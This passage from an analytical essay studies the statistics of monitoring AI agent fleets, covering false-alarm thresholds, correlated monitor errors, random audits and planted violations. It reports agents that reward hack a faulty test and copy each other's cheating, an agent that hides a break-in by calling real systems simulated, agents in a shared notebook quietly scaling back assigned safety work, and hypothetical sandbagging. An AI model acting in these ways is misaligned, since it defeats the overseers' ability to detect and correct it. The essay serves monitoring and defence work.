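Reviewers can therefore find fewer violations when the queue is longer. In the cost table, lengthening the queue from 1,009 reviews to 3,571 adds about 0.6 violations. If reviewers recognise 90% of the violations in the shorter queue, a drop to 84% in the longer one would cancel the gain.

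Reviewer fatigue is still a weak argument for a 5% false discovery rate. Perfect reviewers would find about one violation a week in the list that rate produces. Reviewers who did as badly as the Claude Code testers would still find 1.2 a week in the queue of 1,009. The evidence supports making the queue somewhat shorter than the cost rule gives and spending money to keep reviewers alert.

One way to help reviewers catch rare violations is to plant known ones among the real cases. Airport scanners similarly project images of fake weapons into passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Extra trials with a known target and feedback improved detection of the real targets, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit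 depended on how often each kind appeared in the extra trials. Planted transcripts that show only crude misconduct may therefore do little to help reviewers notice subtle sabotage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends planting errors and moving people between tasks so that nobody spends too long on the same kind of review.

### A different threshold for each response

Reading an ordinary run does little harm, but pausing an agent or accusing somebody can do a lot. If acting on an ordinary case costs $H$, and acting on a real violation prevents a net loss of $L$, then acting is worthwhile when

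$$pL > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{H}{H + L}$$

For a 50-dollar review, this gives almost exactly the same cut-off as before. The figures below are invented, but they show how widely the cut-off can vary:

| Response | Cost if the case is ordinary | Net loss prevented if it is real | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second automated check | 50 cents | 500,000 dollars | 1 in 1 million |
| Human review | 50 dollars | 500,000 dollars | 1 in 10,000 |
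| Pausing one agent | 2,000 dollars | 500,000 dollars | 1 in 250 |
| Withdrawing a model | 10 million dollars | 20 million dollars | 1 in 3 |
| Public accusation | Ten times the loss prevented | | 10 in 11 |

The average run in the example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a violation. If a second automated check costs 50 cents, the company should check every run again unless the first monitor has almost ruled out a violation.

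Claude Code's automatic approval system starts with a check that takes little compute. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for building the system. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, the first check wrongly flags about 8.5% of real traffic, which is tolerable because a flag only leads to a closer check. The security company Backslash Security reports that the whole system blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions but lets through 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

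The responses further down the table also need evidence about different things. A transcript that proves a single attack would justify pausing the agent, but withdrawing the model requires evidence about its tendency to attack. Publicly accusing a customer requires evidence that the customer intended the attack.

Criminal law also matches the proof it requires to the consequences. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) puts the standard for a conviction between 90% and 99%. Teichman (2018) describes offences designed to need less proof, which carry lighter punishments because the risk of error is higher. A company could likewise restrict an agent's permissions on evidence too weak to justify shutting it down.

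In June 2025, OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT user's account over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a Korean legal column by 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, OpenAI says the conversations met its standard for suspension but not its higher standard for contacting the police. The province has sued. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that the case centres on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company, and that all the claims are untested.

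A lower standard might have led OpenAI to report this user, but one terrible miss doesn't show where the standard should be, because that also depends on how many harmless people OpenAI would report to the police under a lower standard and what would happen to them. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for that number. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 referrals is too many or too few without knowing how many accounts OpenAI considered and how many referrals were justified.

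## What if agents, or monitors, go wrong together?

Most of the calculations so far assume that false alarms on different runs are unrelated. Under that assumption, a week expected to produce 1,000 false alarms will nearly always produce between 940 and 1,060. The assumption fails for a fleet of AI agents in several ways.

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same weaknesses. Copies with the same instructions also share any mistake in those instructions. Agents that read one another's work can pick up each other's habits. A monitor that misreads one harmless transcript will probably misread every similar one. This happened with the monitor that gave its top score to 63% of harmless runs.

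Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how similarly copies of a model can behave. When 30 agents started the same game-building job at the same time, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity wrote programs that requested a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. A monitor that flagged every excessive request would have raised an enormous number of flags, all with the same cause. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

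### The same average, very different weeks

Suppose a company tests 5,000 ordinary configurations every week, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 10% target. If the p-values are independent, the procedure flags something in 10% of weeks, usually only one configuration. Now suppose all 5,000 do the same work and the monitor misreads them in the same way, so they all get the same p-value. The procedure's loosest limit, at rank 5,000, is 10%. The shared p-value is at or below that limit in 10% of weeks, and in those weeks the procedure flags all 5,000.

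| How the p-values vary | False discovery rate | Weeks with any flag | Typical false alarms in such a week | Average false alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.12 |
| In 50 groups of 100 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 12 |
| All together | 10% | 10% | 5,000 | 500 |

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the same in every row because, in a fleet with no real problems, it depends only on how often a week has any flags, not on how many. A team that can review 50 cases a week would hardly notice the false alarms in the first row. In the last row, one bad week would give the team 100 weeks of work.

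Correlation also weakens the evidence against a single configuration. In the earlier example, a configuration had 22 flags where 10 were expected, which gave a p-value of 0.07%. But if the monitor's mistakes come in batches of five nearly identical runs, the expected 10 flags amount to two batches, and reaching 22 takes five. An ordinary configuration has about a 5% chance of getting five or more batches, so about 260 of 5,000 ordinary configurations would reach 22 flags, compared with three or four if the mistakes were independent.

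A second monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations independently, 1% of violations will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5%.

### How closely do funds move together?

Fund researchers face a milder version of the problem, because funds that own similar shares have good and bad months together. Barras and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which every fund has a true alpha of zero and all the funds' residuals are perfectly correlated. Every fund would then have the same p-value, and they admit that their estimate of the null proportion, the share of funds with zero alpha, would be seriously wrong at any cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, for example, the estimates would average out to the correct 100%, but any single estimate would be 250% if the shared p-value was above 0.6 and zero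 otherwise.

Real funds are far from this extreme. The average correlation between the residuals of two funds was 0.08, and 15% of pairs had no month of data in common. When Barras and colleagues simulated funds with the correlations found in their data, the estimates were close to the true values and about as precise as those for independent funds.

A correlation of 0.08 could make the estimated null proportion less reliable for a fleet of agents than for funds, because a company would normally use a one-sided test on its agents. Shared good luck moves every p-value in the same direction in a one-sided test, whereas in a two-sided test it moves some results away from zero and others towards it, so its effects on the p-values partly cancel out. Suppose the results of 5,000 ordinary configurations follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.08 between every pair. At a cut-off of 0.5, the standard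 error of the estimated null proportion would be about 5 percentage points with a two-sided test and 23 with a one-sided test, compared with 1.4 if the configurations were independent.

The more similar the agents' situations are, the more closely a fleet of copies resembles the extreme case. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, so even copies with the same task don't all go wrong together. But Anthropic reports that its four known break-ins all happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. A single setup error had connected the tests to the internet. Agents that do different work for different customers may be as loosely correlated as funds, until an update changes the model they all use.

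### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that can see each other's work may copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The misconduct studied was reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is checked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem.

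A single line in shared instructions can make many agents misbehave at once, without any contact between them. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

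Seeing a teammate's work had an even larger effect. When the shared record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. The effect varied greatly between models. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

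Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other 191 agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 agents per network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. That comparison may overstate how much cheating spreads, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its neighbours to cheat. The experiments that changed only what an agent saw are better evidence that agents copy each other.

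All 57 cheats in such a network would be real violations, but they wouldn't be independent evidence of a bad model. In teams of 256 whose shared record was empty, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. A company that scanned several teams might therefore find almost no cheating in most of them and dozens of cases in one.

In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats even though it ran on the same model as the agents, so a monitor can share an agent's model without failing in the same way. But catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. A company that flags a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore get more cheating. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat would help. Warnings from honest agents did help, but they worked much better before the system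 had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

Cheating spread more readily than it persisted. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The experiments used only programming tasks with a faulty test, most used a single model, and in most Vaid planted the first cheat. They show that misconduct can spread quickly, but not how often it does so in real fleets.

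Agents have also reportedly coordinated outside such experiments. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents were communicating and collaborating before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Doubts in a shared notebook

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a quieter case, which the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) retells in detail. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety experiment. Their task was to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. One agent became uneasy about this, though it accepted that the research was legitimate. It decided to stop looking for new techniques and only improve existing ones, and it wrote the decision in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same.

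The researchers mostly followed the project through automated scores and summaries, which still looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook, and found that the partial refusal had spread to several agents.

thezvi doubts that this was a failure of alignment, since the task was to find new ways of corrupting models and a model might reasonably hesitate. He thinks Claude should be free to refuse such work, but should do so openly. For monitoring, the case is worrying even if the agents' reasons were good. Comparing the agents' scores with one another would have revealed little, because several had changed course together. The agents had also written down what they were doing, which a scheming agent might not do.

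The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group of agents may not have the safety properties of its members, and that many current monitoring methods will probably need changes to work on groups.

### What the remedies cost

The *Benjamini-Yekutieli correction* keeps the FDR within its target however the p-values depend on one another. It divides every limit in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure by

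$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of tests. For 100,000 runs the sum is about 12.1, so a lone violation would need a p-value of one in 12 million instead of one in a million. For 5,000 configurations it is about 9.1, and a lone bad configuration would need 29 flags instead of 26 (e-BH, which also tolerates any dependence, needed 30). A configuration with twice the normal flag rate would reach 29 flags in about 3% of weeks, compared with 11% for 26 flags.

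The correction makes mass false alarms rarer but no smaller. In the example where all 5,000 p-values are the same, it would flag the whole fleet about once every 91 weeks instead of once every ten. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee already holds under some common kinds of positive correlation, so a company could lose sensitivity to real anomalies by applying the correction and gain little in return.

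Resampling whole clusters shows how far the number of flags can swing. Instead of simulating the fleet one run at a time, the company draws whole teams, customers or days, much as Fama and French drew whole months, so that runs that went wrong together stay together. This reveals how little independent evidence there is. If each cluster has $n$ runs and any two runs in a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ runs are worth only about

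$$\frac{N}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The 12 networks in the cheating experiment had 2,292 agents that weren't planted, 191 in each. With a correlation of 0.1 inside each network, they would be worth about 115 independent agents. The company also has to know which runs belong together. For a flaw in the model's weights, all the copies form one cluster, and a company can't learn anything by resampling a single cluster.

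Another remedy, which takes less work, is to group similar flags into one case. If 1,000 flags come from 20 misreadings, a reviewer can read a few from each group, and fixing the monitor may prevent the rest. Vaid first used an automatic detector whose flags were right 78% of the time. After a revision, at least 99.4% were right in the next six experiments. But a group of harmless flags can contain a real violation. If one flag in a group of 50 is real, a reviewer who reads three at random has a 6% chance of reading it.

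The statistician Bradley Efron proposed a different repair, the *empirical null*. The usual calculation assumes in advance how the results of ordinary cases are spread. Efron's method estimates this from the middle of the observed results, where nearly every case should be ordinary. In its simplest form, an analyst converts each result to a z-score, which should average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 if the case is ordinary. The analyst then fits the actual centre $\delta$ and width $\sigma$ to the middle of the data and replaces each score $z$ with

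$$\frac{z - \delta}{\sigma}$$

This helps when ordinary configurations differ in ways the company hasn't accounted for. In an earlier example, their expected flag counts varied around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Including this variation in the null raises the p-value of 22 flags from 0.07% to 0.4%. The null correctly predicts that about 22 of 5,000 ordinary configurations will have at least 22 flags, while the simpler calculation predicts three or four. But a lone bad configuration would then need 31 flags to be detected, and one with twice the normal rate would get that many in only about 1% of weeks.

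### When the whole fleet shares a fault

An empirical null describes whatever behaviour is common in the fleet, even if that behaviour is bad. Suppose configurations average 10 flags each, and an update makes the agents in 80% of them break more rules, doubling their average to 20. The fitted centre will move close to 20, so the misbehaving majority will look ordinary and the configurations that still average 10 will look unusually clean.

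In a more extreme example from the cheating experiments, 94% of agents cheated when they could see an accepted cheat. A method that learned what was normal from those agents would treat cheating as ordinary behaviour and the 6% who followed the rule as anomalies. Better statistics can't solve this, because comparing agents with each other doesn't show which group is behaving well.

A company therefore needs a standard from outside the fleet, such as the previous model's flag rate on the same tasks. It could also run another developer's model on those tasks, although that model might have the same fault. In the cheating experiments, a comparison among several of OpenAI's models would have missed the problem, but one that included Claude Opus 5.5 would have exposed it.

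When a task has a known right answer, monitors can check an agent's work without comparing it to other agents' work. In the cheating experiments, every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a submission that passed it was worth investigating even if every other agent's submission had passed too.

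## How can missed violations be counted when nobody saw them?

Reviewers find out which flags are false alarms by reading them. Nobody reads the runs that the monitor passed, so missed violations remain in the company's records, indistinguishable from ordinary runs. If the company raises its threshold, it will see fewer false alarms without seeing the extra violations that now get through. The most direct way to find out about them is to read some unflagged runs.

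### Reading unflagged runs at random

Suppose people read 3,000 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find no violations. If a share $p$ of all unflagged runs were violations, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. This is the *rule of three*: if an event doesn't occur in $n$ random cases, the upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If the sample contains one violation, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

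A violation rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 violations among a million unflagged runs. In the first section's example, the monitor caught nine violations and missed one among about 99,000 unflagged runs. A sample of 3,000 of those runs has only a 3% chance of including the missed violation. If the sample contains no violations, the company knows only that the monitor missed fewer than about 100, so it might have caught 90% of all violations or as few as 8%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes the same problem. If 1% of all cases matter, an audit showing that missed cases make up at most 0.5% of the total guarantees only that the search found at least half of the cases that matter.

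The company in the example would have to read about 26,000 unflagged runs, and find no violations in them, to show that its monitor caught at least half of the violations. A team that reads 50 runs a week would need more than a year to read the first 3,000.

The rule also assumes that readers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only a share $s$, the limit becomes $3/(ns)$. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this adjustment in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to plan a search for faulty test tasks, such as ones where the agent can look up the answer. To rule out a fault rate of 5%, they calculated that people who spot 80% of faults would have to read about 75 transcripts, and an AI scanner that spots 50% would have to read about 120. If readers spot 80% of violations and find none in 3,000 runs, the limit is 1,250 violations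 per million runs.

Treating the upper limit as the actual rate would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. At the earlier costs of $50 for a review and $500,000 for a missed violation, a rate of 0.1% would justify reading all 96,000 remaining runs. That would cost $4.8 million and find one violation. Drug regulators require the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says this can make some of them look more common than they are.

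### Reading more of the medium scores

A company can learn more from the same number of reviews if it knows where missed violations are likely to be. In the bell-curve model from the first section, about 90% of them are in the top-scoring tenth of unflagged runs. For example, if a million unflagged runs include 100,000 with medium scores and 900,000 with low scores, reviewers could read 1,500 from each group.

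Each medium-scoring run they read then stands for about 67 runs, and each low-scoring run stands for 600. The estimated number of missed violations is

$$\sum_j \frac{N_j}{n_j}\, x_j$$

where group $j$ has $N_j$ runs, of which reviewers read $n_j$ and find $x_j$ violations. If they find three violations among the medium scores and none among the low ones, the estimate is 200. Without the weights, three violations in 3,000 runs would suggest 1,000 in a million. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) weights its samples in the same way to estimate how often a model's answers are right, after sorting them by how confident the model was.

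If reviewers find nothing, the upper limit depends on how strongly misses concentrate among the medium scores:

| Share of missed violations with medium scores | Upper limit from 3,000 runs at random | Upper limit from 1,500 runs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 1,000 | 220 |
| At least 50% | 1,000 | 360 |
| At least 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unknown | 1,000 | 1,800 |

In the first row, the average missed violation has a 1.4% chance of being reviewed, compared with 0.3% in a plain random sample. The split sample does better as long as medium-scoring runs, which are a tenth of the total, contain more than a tenth of the misses. That assumption seems safe for clumsy agents but less safe for a careful saboteur, whose runs may get low scores. A sample with no violations can't confirm it. In the last row, all the missed violations could be in low-scoring runs, of which reviewers read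 only one in 600.

### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed.

A company can do the same with two monitors that read the same runs. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 violations flagged by the first monitor and 50 flagged by the second, and 30 of these are on both lists. The first monitor found 30 of the second one's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all violations, there are 100 in total:

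$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

The two monitors found 80 different violations between them, so together they missed about 20. Chapman's formula, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1) - 1$, corrects a bias in small samples and gives an estimated total of 99. The 95% range for the total is about 84 to 115, so the number missed could be from about 4 to 35.

Reviewers have to confirm the flags before the estimate is made, because false alarms can inflate it. If the second list also contained 50 false alarms, none of them on the first list, the estimate would double to 200. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) checks such estimates against a complete record of the links in a computer-checked proof. It shows that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true count divided by the other list's precision, which is the share of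 its entries that are correct.

A shared blind spot has the opposite effect. Suppose 200 violations occurred, 100 blatant and 100 subtle. Each monitor catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Each monitor then finds 100 violations, 82 of which are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of 122. Since the monitors found 118 between them, the company would conclude that it had missed about four violations, when it had actually missed 82.

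*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much the choice of records matters. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that forwards the logs, so that some actions never reached a log. He or she then estimated the total number of actions from three incomplete records: the agent software's own trace, the receiving server's log, and the final state of the files and data. The 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 90% of runs if another 23, excluded because of problems with their records, count as failures. With only the trace and the server log, which lost entries in the same outages, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

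The estimate can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth more common for actions that left no trace in the final state. The range was barely wider than before, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time.

Theodoro studied missing log entries, but a company choosing monitors to detect violations faces a similar problem. Two language models that read the same transcript may well overlook the same violations. This is less likely if the company pairs a language model with a program that checks afterwards which files have changed.

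People also make different errors than language models do. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine screenings of the same research literature, some by people and some by language models. Of 316 relevant records, seven were found in only one screening, and in each case that screening was done by people. The comparison couldn't count relevant records that all nine screenings missed, because nobody checked the records that none of them had picked out.

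If the second list comes from people reading runs at random, a subtle violation is as likely to be in their sample as a blatant one. This works well for common violations. If agents skip a required log entry in 20% of runs, people who read 500 random runs will find about 100 cases. If the monitor flagged 70 of those, its power is about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. If a violation occurs in only one in 10,000 runs, a sample of that size would almost always contain no cases.

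### Planting known violations

Because real violations are scarce, a company can write or stage runs that contain misconduct, mix them with real runs, and count how many of the planted ones its system catches.

Suppose an operator plants 200 violations. The monitor flags 180 of them, a second automated stage passes on 120 of those, and reviewers recognise 90. The monitor's power is 90%, but the whole system's power is only 45%. If the system also caught nine real violations that week, and real ones are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 20 in total. Even if the system had caught all 200 planted violations, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as about 1.5%, the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three.

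The research organisation GovAI argues that companies publish too little about how well their monitoring works. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filtering. GovAI also wants companies to publish how many of these cases reviewers escalate and how long detection takes. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is another two-list comparison with the same weakness, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

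The results apply only to violations like the planted ones. Suppose half of a company's real violations resemble its planted cases and the system catches 45% of them, while the other half are subtler and it catches 5%. The true power is then 25%, so the nine violations it caught suggest a total of about 36, rather than the 20 estimated from the planted cases. Planting more cases of the same kind would make the 45% figure more precise but would not correct this error.

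Realistic cases are hard to produce because a company can only plant misconduct that it has already seen or thought of. Mohl and colleagues found so few clear faults in ordinary transcripts that they altered tasks and prompts to create some. They used these only to develop their scanners and tested them on unaltered transcripts, where success varied widely between benchmarks. A company with almost no confirmed violations can't run the test on unaltered transcripts, but it can at least vary its planted cases and report the results for each kind separately, so that a high score on crude attacks doesn't hide a low one on subtle sabotage.

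### What a 0.2% sample covers

A monitor that catches every planted case still misses whatever it never reads. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company sampled some of its internal traffic at 0.2%. At that rate, a single suspicious message has a 1 in 500 chance of being in the sample. If a run contains 1,000 suspicious messages, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is

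$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{1000} \approx 86\%$$

Real misconduct may take up a much smaller share of a run. In one of the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it found a real company with a similar name. It spent roughly 150 of the run's 2,074 actions attacking that company. A monitor that sampled 0.2% of actions would have had about a 26% chance of reading at least one action from the attack.

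These calculations assume that the company picks each message independently. If it picks whole runs instead, it reads either all of a run's messages or none:

| Suspicious messages | Chance of reading at least one, sampling 0.2% of messages | Chance of reading at least one, sampling 0.2% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 in the same run | 86% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 in different runs | 86% | 86% |

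Sampling individual messages seems better, but a message can be hard to judge without context. For example, deleting a folder may be fine or disastrous depending on what the user asked for. Sampling messages near the end of long runs, as suggested earlier, gives the monitor that context because the input for those messages includes the run's history.

The 86% is the chance that the monitor reads a suspicious message, but the monitor must also recognise the message as suspicious. If it had an independent 50% chance of recognising each suspicious message it read, the chance of catching the run would be 63%. But its errors within one run are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic's newer offline monitors would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5 because the agent kept describing real systems as simulated, and reading more of its reasoning might not have helped.

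The meaning of a clean audit also depends on whether reviewers sample messages or whole runs. If they read 3,000 random messages and find no violations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the share of messages with violations. If every run has 1,000 messages, every run could still contain one violation.

### Violations that nobody would recognise

If readers recognise a share $s$ of violations and find none in $n$ runs, the upper limit on the violation rate is $3/(ns)$. For any number of runs, this limit grows as $s$ approaches zero, until it no longer rules out any violation rate. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers who see a report of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

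Better tools can help people recognise more faults. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues built found some that their human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided, or could not have found at all. But the reviewers saw the scanners' output before grading the test transcripts, and a fault that both the scanners and the reviewers missed would have counted as a correct pass.

Suppose an agent helping with safety research deliberately does the work slightly worse than it could. Its transcript shows a reasonable experiment with a disappointing result. The monitor gives the transcript a low suspicion score, a reviewer who reads every line also finds nothing wrong, and nobody plants a similar test case because nobody knows what one would look like. Even if the company read all of its transcripts, it could not put an upper limit on how often this happens without an outside comparison, such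 as another developer's model running the same experiment.
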